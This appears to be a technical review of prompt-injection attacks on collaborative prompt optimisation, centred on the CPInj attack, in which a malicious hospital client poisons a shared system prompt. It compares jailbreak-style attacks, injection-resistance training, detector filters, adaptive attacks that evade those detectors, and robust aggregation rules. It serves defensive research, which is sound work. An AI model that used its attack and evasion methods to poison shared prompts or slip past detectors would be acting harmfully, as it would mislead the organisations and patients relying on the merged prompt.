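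If the tests had 100 questions, at least two of the published ASRs also conflict with the accuracies beside them. CPInj's ASR of 10.20% for Qwen on LiveBench implies that Qwen still answered at least 44 questions correctly, but its reported accuracy is 42%. QueryGCG's ASR of 7.00% for GPT-4o on AIME implies an accuracy of at least 93%, but the reported accuracy is 69%. The tables may contain errors, or the figures may come from separate runs. These conflicts do not affect the large falls on PubMedQA, but they are another reason to rely mainly on accuracy.

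### Attacks designed for a single model

CPInj would be less remarkable if any hostile text had the same effect. Liao and colleagues compared it with four attacks that other researchers had designed for a single model. CatAttack appends ready-made distracting phrases. QueryGCG searches for a harmful suffix by repeatedly querying a model. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine an attack over many attempts, and their original purpose was to make a chatbot break its rules. The accuracies for GPT-4o, in per cent and without a defence, were:

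| Attack | AIME | AoPS | LiveBench | FOLIO | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 45 | 33 | 77 | 71 |
| CatAttack | 63 | 49 | 32 | 67 | 69 |
| QueryGCG | 69 | 45 | 33 | 69 | 74 |
| TAP | 70 | 47 | 31 | 63 | 65 |
| PAIR | 45 | 26 | 34 | 62 | 63 |
| CPInj | 64 | 21 | 18 | 51 | 51 |

CatAttack and QueryGCG mostly had little effect, lowering accuracy by an average of 4 and 3 points respectively across all three models and five benchmarks. In several cases accuracy was higher than without an attack. The origin of QueryGCG suggests why. It derives from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), which aimed to make one model produce a particular string. The paper reports that random token replacements, chosen by querying the model, outperformed an earlier attack with access to the model's gradients by about 30%. An exact sequence of tokens can work well when it reaches the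 model unchanged, but a server that summarises prompts will usually reword or drop it.

A defender cannot assume that merging and editing will always neutralise a crude attack. QueryGCG cut Qwen's accuracy on PubMedQA from 81% to 50%, and CatAttack cut its accuracy on LiveBench from 67% to 44%, close to the 42% under CPInj.

Liao and colleagues also examined which answers changed, using Gemini on AoPS and GPT-4o on FOLIO. Under CatAttack and QueryGCG, the later process repaired much of the damage. Under CPInj, considerably more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With Gemini, CPInj more often disrupted proofs and numerical answers, while the simpler attacks mainly affected surface features of the response.

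PAIR refines its text repeatedly but was not designed to survive merging. It still reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME to 45%, while CPInj reduced it only to 64%. On AoPS, the two attacks were close, at 26% for PAIR and 21% for CPInj. Repeated refinement alone can therefore sometimes be enough. CPInj did much more damage on LiveBench, FOLIO and PubMedQA, which is consistent with objectives specific to collaboration mattering on some tasks.

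In a further comparison, CatAttack and QueryGCG started from the same malicious prompt as CPInj. On AoPS, they reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 22% and 24%, almost as far as CPInj did, so the starting prompt seems to explain nearly all of the damage on that benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, both attacks left accuracy at least 5 points above CPInj's level, and on LiveBench, FOLIO and PubMedQA the gap was between 12 and 21 points. CPInj's repeated rewriting probably explains these gaps.

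### Which objectives matter

Liao and colleagues separated the three conditions by running CPInj with only some groups of objectives, using GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA. Accuracy was 75% without an attack and 59% under the full attack. The harm objectives alone lowered it to 35%. Harm with stealth gave 40%, and harm with persistence gave 49%. Persistence alone gave 57%, stealth alone gave 69%, and the two together gave 75%, the same as no attack.

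When the server has no defence, an attacker loses effectiveness by trying to satisfy all three conditions. This is expected for stealth, which has no value if nobody is checking. It is more surprising for persistence, because the merge and the honest edits happen with or without a defence. In this experiment, harmful text survived both well enough without the persistence objectives.

Liao and colleagues argue that persistence and stealth help once the server tries to purify the merged prompt, noting that the attack with harm objectives alone became much weaker under APAgg, their purifying merge. But the other effective combinations also became much weaker, and all six ended between 68% and 76%, a range too narrow to tell them apart with 100 questions. The three conditions are still a sensible description of what an attacker needs, but this ablation is weak evidence that each group of objectives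 contributes separately.

The results also vary in ways that the attack's design does not easily explain. The full attack has six objectives, two in each group. Removing any one of them weakened the attack, leaving accuracy between 63% and 77%, but accuracy was only 35% when just the two harm objectives were kept. Changing the relative weights of the six objectives produced accuracies from 14% to 75%. Some of this may come from how the objectives interact, and some is probably variation between runs. The default version of CPInj was not the most damaging one, so its results should not be treated as an upper limit on what a malicious client could do.

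### One attacker among fifteen

In the main experiments, the attacker controls a third of the clients, which Liao and colleagues describe as a stress test. They therefore also ran a larger collaboration in which one of 15 clients (6.67%) was malicious, using GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA. The attack was weaker but still reduced accuracy compared with a clean run. The clean run is the right comparison because Chen and colleagues found that splitting a dataset among more clients can lower accuracy even when everyone is honest.

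Whether even 6.67% is realistic depends on the setting. Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise attack research for assuming shares of clients that no attacker could obtain. For example, an attacker with 25% of the clients of a keyboard app with about a billion installations would control 250 million phones. They found that numerical federated learning held up well with simple defences at shares they consider practical. They argue that attacks of this kind are unlikely to be a major risk for collaborations between organisations such as banks and hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

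That argument concerns how likely an attack is, and it applies whether the hospitals in a consortium share model weights or prompts. It does not bear on how much damage an intruder could do after taking over one of three hospitals' accounts, the proportion Liao and colleagues tested.

The reassuring results for small malicious shares may not carry over to text either. When a server averages numerical updates from 15 clients, each update has a weight of one fifteenth, though a malicious client can compensate by sending a very large update. A text summary has no such weights. If the merging model keeps one client's instruction, the whole instruction appears in the global prompt, and every client's model may follow it as closely as advice that all 15 had written. The malicious share affects how likely the instruction is to survive, but not necessarily how much harm it does afterwards.

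### Harming only some people

An attacker might also want the shared prompt to treat one group of people differently and otherwise work normally. This could be harder to notice, because average accuracy would hardly change. Liao and colleagues tested this with questions about age from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The attacker wanted the model to choose "unknown" on answerable questions about a target group, and to behave normally on questions about anyone else.

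CPInj achieved this on 26.1% of the target questions. The rates for CatAttack, QueryGCG, PAIR and TAP were 13.0%, 8.7%, 4.3% and zero. These percentages fit a set of 23 target questions, so CPInj succeeded on six and CatAttack on three. A difference of three questions is too small to show that CPInj is better at this task.

The attack was also not selective, as CPInj evidently made the model more reluctant to answer for both groups. Under CPInj, the model wrongly chose "unknown" on 31.6% of the non-target questions (consistent with six out of 19), while in the clean run it never did so. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 88%, so a client that checked it would have had some chance of noticing the attack.

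## Resistance of the model at inference

A harmful instruction in the final global prompt does damage only if a model follows it when answering a question. A model that disregards such instructions is therefore the last line of defence, and it works even when the server and the honest clients have missed them.

Liao and colleagues treat resistance at inference as an inherent property of the language model, and they put all the defences they test at the server. They call methods that train a model against injection, or that mark off untrusted text, largely orthogonal to their problem. Their accuracy figures reflect whatever resistance the models already had, because the models answered the test questions under the poisoned prompt. But by default, each run used one family of models for every role. If Gemini loses more accuracy than GPT-4o, it may follow the poisoned prompt more closely at inference,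 or it may have written a more effective attack. Running several models on the same poisoned prompt would separate the two explanations. The experiments also do not show whether extra training would help, or whether it matters where in the model's input the prompt appears.

### How a model learns to ignore injected text

Prompt injection usually arrives in data. Suppose a patient's notes include a referral letter with a hidden line telling the model to answer yes. The model receives the hospital's prompt and the letter as one stretch of text, with no reliable sign of which part to obey. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice. A caller with a whistle of the right pitch could imitate a signal and make free calls, until the phone system put signals and voice on separate channels.

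StruQ separates the prompt from the data. A program in front of the model puts them in separate fields, divided by reserved markers. It also filters those markers out of the data so that an attacker cannot fake a boundary. StruQ then trains the model on ordinary examples, with an instruction in the prompt field, and on attacked examples, with an extra instruction in the data field that the correct response ignores. Chen, Piet and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response obeys the hidden instruction. On Llama and Mistral models, StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack they tried to below 2%. On Llama, it cut the rate for TAP from 97% to 9%. It was much weaker against GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens and still succeeded 58% of the time.

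For each input that contains an injection, *SecAlign* (2024) gives the model one response to the real instruction and one to the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), this training reduced the success of strong optimised attacks to about zero. The same paper presents attacks tailored to the model's architecture that break fine-tuned defences of this kind.

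Spotlighting, described by Hines, Lopez and colleagues in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), needs no training. The defender marks the start and end of untrusted text, or inserts a special symbol throughout it, and tells the model about the marking. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for emails that inserted a marker every eight characters. This version worked mainly by breaking the attack's trigger words into unfamiliar tokens, so its success is weak evidence that the model had learned which text to distrust.

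An instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several levels of trust. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the highest priority to the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The user's message comes next, and the output of tools, such as web pages, comes last. The model should still follow a lower-level instruction that fits the higher ones, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish. If the two conflict, it should ignore the lower one or refuse. For many conflicts, the model is trained to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-level instruction. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the training data left out. Merely describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well.

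### When the attacker helps write the trusted prompt

These defences all assume that the attacker's text arrives in the less trusted part of the input. In StruQ's threat model, the attacker can change the data in any way but cannot modify the prompt. Wallace and colleagues assume that only the developer can write the system message. In collaborative prompt optimisation, however, Hospital C helps write the merged prompt, which every hospital's model receives as its system message.

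The merge turns data into instructions. When the server asks a model to summarise three local prompts, those prompts are data, and a model with StruQ's training should not obey them. It should still summarise them, so if Hospital C's prompt contains a harmful rule for judging doses, a faithful summary will contain the rule too, and the server will send it out as an instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares an instruction hierarchy to a "no write up" rule in computer security, which stops less trusted sources from overriding more trusted ones. Collaborative prompt optimisation breaks such a rule by design, because it lets clients write part of the system prompt.

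Marking the clients' contributions as untrusted would not solve this, because models that ignored every client instruction would ignore Hospital A's kidney check along with Hospital C's harmful rule.

Hierarchy training could even help the attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that once text carries a privileged label, a model's training gives that text greater influence. Results from OpenAI fit this concern. Further hierarchy training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user messages from 0.84 to 0.95, and its score on System IFEval, a test of following instructions in the system message, from 0.92 to 0.96. If a clinician's user message asks for the kidney results to be checked first, but the merged prompt in the system message contains a contrary rule, a model with this training should follow the merged prompt.

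The CPInj attack lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on PubMedQA by 16 points, even though, according to Chen, Piet and colleagues, OpenAI had deployed the instruction hierarchy in that model. The hierarchy did not stop the attack, but without a version of the model that lacks instruction hierarchy training, we cannot tell whether that training helped or hurt.

One possible remedy is to put a fixed task description that no client can edit in the system message and move the merged prompt to a level below it, so that the model has something trusted to compare the clients' advice with. An instruction to answer wrongly would then conflict with the task description, but bad advice about how to do the task might not, and the model would probably follow it. The training would also have to work for whichever two levels the hospitals used. OpenAI's further training left GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts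 between system and developer messages unchanged at 0.86.

### Open harm and bad advice

Safety training offers some protection wherever an instruction appears, because it teaches a model to refuse certain requests whoever makes them. If the global prompt told models to recommend lethal doses, a model might well refuse. Wallace and colleagues tested a similar case by putting jailbreaks, texts designed to defeat safety training, in the system message and pairing them with unsafe requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. The hierarchy-trained model was over 30% more robust than the baseline, even though its hierarchy training included no jailbreaks. However, these requests were openly dangerous, so the result may not carry over to subtler instructions.

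Safety behaviour can also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. If the hospitals kept similar instructions in their global prompt, a malicious client could try to weaken those instructions.

CPInj is mainly meant to cause a less conspicuous failure, in which otherwise sound reasoning contains one plausible error and the answer has the expected format. Suppose the global prompt tells models to accept a dose in the normal range as sufficient evidence that a drug is suitable. This looks like ordinary task guidance and gives the right answer for many patients, but it gives the wrong answer about metformin for Hospital A's patient with severe kidney disease. Chen, Piet and colleagues point out that a seemingly harmless instruction can do damage because of the application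 that receives it, so safety training and filters designed to stop jailbreaks cannot catch it. Even an explicit request for a mistake can be legitimate, since teachers ask for flawed solutions for their students to correct.

A capable model might know enough about metformin to override the bad advice. However, prompt optimisation is most useful where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, such as which units a particular hospital's laboratory uses. A model that ignored all guidance it disagreed with would reject useful corrections as well as harmful advice.

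### What tests of current models measure

Developers' and independent tests show that the best current models resist most injections:

| Model | Where the attacker's text arrives | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Content that the model processes | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | User message | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Material from a tool | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attack | 0.01% |
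| GPT-6 Sol | External content | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Content that the model processes | 2.3% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Content that the model processes | 2.5% within 15 |

The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's system card, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a separate test of browser agents across 129 scenarios. The GPT-5.6 figures come from OpenAI's August 2026 update, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The GPT-6 Sol figures are OpenAI's from October. Cross (2026) reports them in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* as robustness scores of 99.99% and 97.13%, and the table lists the corresponding failure rates.

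The Gemini 4 results come from AI safety company Gray Swan's tracker, which also covers Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini 4 on injection, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. At the other extreme, attacks compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A hospital that runs an open-weight model to keep its records away from a provider should therefore check that model's resistance separately.

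Figures from different tests are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 3.77% in OpenAI's tests with tools, but on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time.

None of these figures measures resistance to a poisoned system prompt. OpenAI's direct tests cover users who try to override higher-priority instructions, and its indirect tests cover text that arrives through tools. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes the threat as malicious instructions in the data or tools that a model uses. A model passes such tests by following its trusted instructions when other text contradicts them, but under CPInj, following those instructions causes the wrong answers.

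The CPInj experiments also used older models. Newer models may be better at recognising bad advice, but they may also follow their system prompts more faithfully, so it is hard to predict whether the attack would do more or less damage today.

### If the model is the only defence

Without a check at the server, the attacker needs persistence and harm but not stealth. Once the harmful text is in the final prompt, the model has to follow it on enough questions and get them wrong as a result. Let q be the share of all questions on which the model follows the harmful instruction, and d the share of those on which doing so turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then

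share of questions lost = q × d

Since d cannot exceed 1, the loss cannot exceed q. A model that followed a poisoned system prompt on only 0.2% of questions would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Gemini-2.5-Pro did far worse under CPInj. It answered 71 PubMedQA questions correctly with the original prompt, and the attack's success rate of 88.73% means it then got 63 of those wrong. If the test had 100 questions, q was probably at least 63%.

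If the attacker knows which model the other hospitals use, it can also test drafts on that model before uploading anything. Repeated attempts help even against models trained to resist injections. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system that trains agents to resist injections in data. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked as known weak spots.

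PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. This could stop a hijacked agent from forwarding private emails. It would do little to prevent a wrong answer about metformin, because answering the question does serve the user's request.

Developers could instead train models on poisoned system prompts directly, but they would need varied examples. PIPETTE retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful attacks found by two automated tools. The model fell for the worst new attack on 19 of the 40 tasks after training on the larger collection of 7,132 attacks, but on 11 after training on the smaller collection of 4,282. The paper attributes this partly to tools that reuse a few tricks in new wording. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. Training against poisoned system prompts looks harder still,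 because the model would have to reject harmful guidance and keep useful guidance that reads much the same. Often only someone who has the correct answers can tell the two apart.

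## Filtering client prompts before they are merged

The server can check each client's prompt before the merge and leave out any that look suspicious. If this pre-aggregation filtering works, harmful text never reaches the honest clients, whose models would treat it as a trusted instruction. An attacker facing a filter therefore needs a prompt that is stealthy as well as harmful and persistent.

Liao and colleagues tested four existing detectors as filters. All four were designed mainly to catch hostile instructions in user messages or in data such as emails and web pages. But a client's prompt consists entirely of instructions, so the presence of an instruction doesn't signal an attack.

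### How the four detectors decide

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to score a text as harmless or hostile. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), it targets explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as assigning the model a harmful role or imitating the special tokens that structure its input. These techniques tend to repeat recognisable patterns. The classifier needs only the client's text, and its smaller version suits computers with few resources.

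DataSentinel tests whether a text can hijack a model. The server asks a detector model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains an instruction, the model may follow that instead and fail to repeat the key. For a detector model g, a request r containing the key, and a client's text x, the rule is:

flag x if the key is missing from g(r + x)

An ordinary model often ignores the injection and repeats the key. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the open-weight model Mistral-7B to be easier to hijack. They alternated between searching for injections that escaped detection and training the model to follow them. They also trained it to repeat the key when the text was clean. In their main tests, the detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks.

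Once DataSentinel has flagged a text, *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove only the injected part. It splits the text where neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning. A version of DataSentinel trained on fragments then finds the earliest point at which the text so far looks contaminated. PromptLocate removes the fragment at that point and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. It also removes text after an injected instruction if the rest is more predictable to a small language model without it. The method assumes that the attacker controls only part of the text, but Hospital C writes its entire upload.

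Attention Tracker examines the internal workings of the model that reads the text. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how much weight each earlier token receives. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that in some heads an injection draws weight away from the original instruction. They identify these heads once, using 30 generated sentences with and without a simple injection, and then calculate:

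focus score = average attention from the last token to the original instruction, across the chosen heads

The detector flags a text if the score falls below a threshold. On one dataset, Llama 3 gave the best results with only about 0.3% of its heads.

The fourth detector is a general LLM that judges whether a prompt contains an injection. In Liao and colleagues' version, attempts to override higher-priority instructions or add hidden goals count as unsafe, while ordinary task and formatting instructions are safe.

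The detectors differ in what the server must be able to access:

| Detector | What the server needs | Can a server with only a closed API run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | The prompt and a small downloadable classifier | No, but it can easily run the classifier on its own machine |
| DataSentinel with PromptLocate | The prompt and fine-tuned open-weight models | No, it also needs hardware to run the models |
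| Attention Tracker | The attention weights of the model reading the prompt | No, unless it runs an open-weight model as a stand-in |
| LLM judge | The prompt and one model call per client | Yes |

Hung and colleagues acknowledge that usually only the developers of a closed model can see its attention scores. But Liao and colleagues report results for Attention Tracker with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and do not say which model supplied the attention patterns. They may have used an open-weight model instead, in which case the detector measured how the prompt affected a different model from the one under attack.

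### Results against CPInj

Under CPInj, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on AIME was 44% with no defence. Attention Tracker raised it to 74%, undoing most of the damage, but with DataSentinel it was only 27%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | No attack | Attack, no filter | Prompt Guard 2 | DataSentinel | Attention Tracker | LLM judge |
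|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 67 | 64 | 66 | 57 | 63 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, AoPS | 45 | 21 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, LiveBench | 33 | 18 | 25 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, PubMedQA | 71 | 51 | 51 | 64 | 57 | 62 |
| Gemini, AIME | 82 | 44 | 61 | 27 | 74 | 47 |
| Gemini, AoPS | 47 | 41 | 36 | 41 | 36 | 44 |
| Gemini, LiveBench | 71 | 55 | 48 | 56 | 67 | 66 |
| Gemini, PubMedQA | 72 | 17 | 28 | 43 | 39 | 40 |
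| Qwen, AoPS | 44 | 26 | 48 | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Qwen, LiveBench | 67 | 42 | 49 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Qwen, FOLIO | 71 | 65 | 71 | 64 | 69 | 54 |
| Qwen, PubMedQA | 81 | 18 | 74 | 57 | 68 | 71 |

Across these rows, the attack lowered average accuracy from 63% to 39%. Filtering raised it to 51% with Attention Tracker, 49% with the LLM judge, 48% with Prompt Guard 2 and 43% with DataSentinel. Attention Tracker, the best on average, recovered about half of the loss. No filter was reliably best. On AoPS, for instance, Prompt Guard 2 fully restored Qwen's accuracy but did not improve GPT-4o's or Gemini's.

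Accuracy was lower with the filter than without it in at least 16 of the 60 combinations of detector, model and benchmark. Seven of these drops occurred with DataSentinel, four each with Attention Tracker and Prompt Guard 2, and one with the LLM judge. Most are small enough to be chance. If each test had 100 questions, only two drops clearly exceed the uncertainty from the choice of questions, both with DataSentinel (17 points for Gemini on AIME and 22 points for Qwen on LiveBench). About 15 of the improvements also clearly exceed that uncertainty. The evidence that filtering sometimes helps is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it sometimes hurts, although variation between runs adds uncertainty to both.

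Even a filter that greatly improves accuracy may not make collaborating worthwhile. On PubMedQA with Gemini, DataSentinel raised accuracy to 43%, still far below the original prompt's 71%.

### How dropping honest prompts can help the attacker

Suppose Hospital A's prompt says that the kidney check takes precedence over any other rule about doses. A detector might mistake this for an attempt to override instructions. If it flags Hospital A's prompt and passes Hospital C's malicious one, the server merges only the prompts from B and C, and the malicious share rises from one third to one half. The server also loses the kidney check, which might have contradicted Hospital C's advice. If the detector flags Hospital B's prompt as well, the global prompt comes entirely from Hospital C.

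How often this happens depends on two rates. Let d be the probability that the detector flags the malicious prompt, and f the probability that it flags an honest one. If the detector judges the three prompts independently, then in any one round

P(the malicious share rises) = (1 − d) × (1 − (1 − f)²)

P(only honest prompts remain) = d × (1 − f²)

A detector that flags 80% of malicious prompts and 30% of honest ones raises the malicious share in 10% of rounds and leaves only honest prompts in 73%. If it flags only 20% of malicious prompts, these figures become 41% and 18%. Filtering lowers the average malicious share of the surviving prompts only if the detector flags malicious prompts more often than honest ones. If it flags both at the same rate, the average stays at one third. A stealthy attack can cause the detector to flag honest prompts more often, because the attacker polishes its prompt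 to look ordinary and honest clients have no reason to do the same.

False alarms could therefore explain the reversals, but this is unproven because Liao and colleagues do not report how often each detector flagged malicious prompts or honest ones. PromptLocate may also have caused the reversals by cutting useful instructions out of honest prompts, which would fit DataSentinel's poor results. Counts of the prompts each filter dropped or edited would help separate these explanations.

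### When the detector flags every prompt

If the detector flags every prompt in a round, the server has nothing to merge and keeps the previous global prompt. This is safe in the first round because the previous prompt is the original task description, but in later rounds it may already contain text from the attacker.

Liao and colleagues say the filter drops flagged prompts, but their pseudocode replaces each one with the current global prompt. With replacement, the server still merges three texts after a false alarm on Hospital A's prompt, so Hospital C's share does not grow in the first round. But if Hospital C's harmful instruction entered the global prompt in an earlier round, the replacement also contains it, so two of the three texts carry it.

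How much performance is lost by keeping the old prompt depends on how much the clients would have improved it. On AIME with Gemini, the published attack success rates imply that the original prompt scored about 81%, compared with 82% after a clean collaboration, so rejecting every prompt in every round would have lowered the score very little. Constant rejection therefore cannot explain DataSentinel's 27%, because it would have left the original prompt in place.

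On AoPS with GPT-4o, the original prompt scored 21% and a clean collaboration reached 45%, so rejecting every client prompt would have lost 24 points. This failure would also have been hard to diagnose, because accuracy with the four detectors was between 14% and 27%, which could mean either that the attack got through or that the filter blocked most of the learning.

An attacker might try to cause such a stall by provoking false alarms. Hospital C cannot edit the uploads from hospitals A and B, but A and B start each round from the global prompt. If a harmless phrase that resembles an injection gets into that prompt, both may upload prompts containing it. The detector could then flag every upload, and the server would keep the old prompt with the phrase still in it, so the same could happen in every later round.

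Such an attack on availability would not be easy, because the phrase must pass the filter once before it can trigger alarms in other clients' prompts. Liao and colleagues did not test it. As a precaution, the server could return to the original task description after several rounds in a row without an accepted prompt.

### Harmful advice that resembles a normal edit

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag benign instructions, and an honest client's prompt consists almost entirely of such instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) scored injected instructions on their own but discarded the results, because the detectors had no surrounding document in which to find an injection. A client's prompt also has no surrounding document.

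Good results on other kinds of text are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on client prompts. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the outputs of software tools and on a benchmark of emails, tables and code. The detectors worked best on text that resembled their training data, and their false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on tool outputs. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, it caught 69% and 58% of injections in two sets of tool outputs but only 10% in the benchmark of emails, tables and code.

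One of the LLM judges in the same tests caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code, but only 1% of injections that changed how the model carried out the user's own task. The judge was asked about unwanted actions, so different wording might have helped. DataSentinel similarly missed 87% of attacks optimised to evade it when the injected task was of the same type as the real one. These weaknesses matter for CPInj because it also leaves the task in place and tries to make the model do it badly.

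If Hospital C's prompt advises approving any drug whose dose is in the normal range, a detector that reads only that prompt will find no hidden command or suspicious formatting. To recognise the harm, it would also need a patient's kidney results or Hospital A's advice.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the filters fail partly because they check each prompt independently. Their defence, APAgg, adds a comparison with the original task during the merge. Comparing clients' prompts with each other would show that Hospitals A and C conflict, but not which of them is right. Honest prompts also differ because the hospitals have different patients and laboratories.

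Better training could at least reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. These classifiers flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data reduced the rate to between 3% and 16% in familiar applications. A server could train a detector on honest clients' edits in the same way. The detector would then be less likely to reject Hospital A's kidney check, but it would still not show whether Hospital C's advice about doses was sound.

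### Attackers who adapt to the detector

CPInj tries out its prompts on a general LLM that looks for suspicious ones, but Liao and colleagues did not tailor the attack to the particular filters in their main experiments. An attacker who knew which filter the server used could probably do better.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Against detectors, they used an automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In a separate test, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning bypassed DataSentinel in every case.

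Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful, so a stricter threshold would also have rejected many harmless ones. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

DataSentinel had performed much better in its developers' own adaptive tests, where it missed at most 6% of attacks except when the injected and real tasks were of the same type. The contrast suggests those tests used weaker attacks than a determined opponent would. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also identifies a structural flaw in the secret-key method that fine-tuning cannot easily repair. Liu's 2026 detection rates come from fixed attacks, so they are upper bounds on the same detectors' rates against an adaptive attacker.

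A malicious client would not normally see the server's scores, so its attack would be harder than in these tests. But it can download Prompt Guard 2 and test drafts privately, and it can partly infer from each new global prompt whether its last upload got through. Keeping the choice of detector secret would slow the attacker down but would not reduce false alarms. For those, Liu recommends testing a detector on the kind of text it will screen. The hospitals could run a few rounds with trusted staff and count how many honest prompts the detector flags before letting it drop any.

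## Merging that resists a malicious minority

A harmful prompt that gets past the filter still has to influence the merge to do damage. Numerical federated learning limits this influence with Byzantine-robust merging rules, which allow for Byzantine clients (ones that may send the server anything). Most of these rules need arithmetic that text does not support, so a server that merges prompts has to limit a hostile client's influence in some other way.

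### Robust rules for numbers

A plain average offers no protection. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no linear combination of the clients' updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. If the server averages K numbers and the honest ones add up to S, an attacker who knows S can make the average equal any value r by sending K × r − S.

Suppose five clients each propose a change to one weight in a model. Four honest clients send 8, 10, 11 and 15, which average 11. The fifth sends −100, and the average of all five becomes −11.2, so one client has reversed the direction of the update.

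*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two alternatives. The median sorts the values and takes the middle one, which here is 10. The trimmed mean removes the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 1 it removes −100 and 15, leaving an average of about 9.7. A real update contains a number for every weight, and both rules treat each weight separately. Both work only if malicious clients are a minority.

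Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's whole update. If at most f of n clients are malicious, each client gets a score:

score = sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Krum chooses the update with the lowest score. In the example, each client's score is based on its two nearest neighbours. The client that sent 10 has a score of 2² + 1² = 5, the other honest clients have scores between 10 and 41, and the malicious client has a score of 23,764, so Krum returns 10. Krum requires n − 2f to be greater than 2, so tolerating one malicious client needs at least five clients. With three hospitals, the formula uses no neighbours and every score is zero.

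These rules limit the damage but do not remove it. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and malicious clients send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. An attacker who knows the rule can do much more damage. Cao, Fang and colleagues report in *FLTrust* (2020) that an attack tailored to Krum raised a digit-recognition model's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90.

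Some loss is unavoidable even with the best rule. For a standard class of problems in which all clients draw data from the same source, Yin and colleagues showed that no rule can achieve an error below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the malicious share, m is the number of clients and n is now the number of examples each client holds. The first term is the price of having attackers. Adding clients does not reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. Giving each client more examples does, because honest updates then lie closer together and leave an attacker less room to hide.

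Hospitals that treat different kinds of patients have data with different distributions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, explain that when honest clients' data differ, their updates naturally diverge, which masks small malicious changes. This makes rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean much weaker.

### A trusted reference: FLTrust

FLTrust avoids relying on the clients to vouch for each other. The server collects a small, clean set of examples, called the root dataset, and computes its own update g₀ from it. It then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score:

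trust = max(0, cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀)

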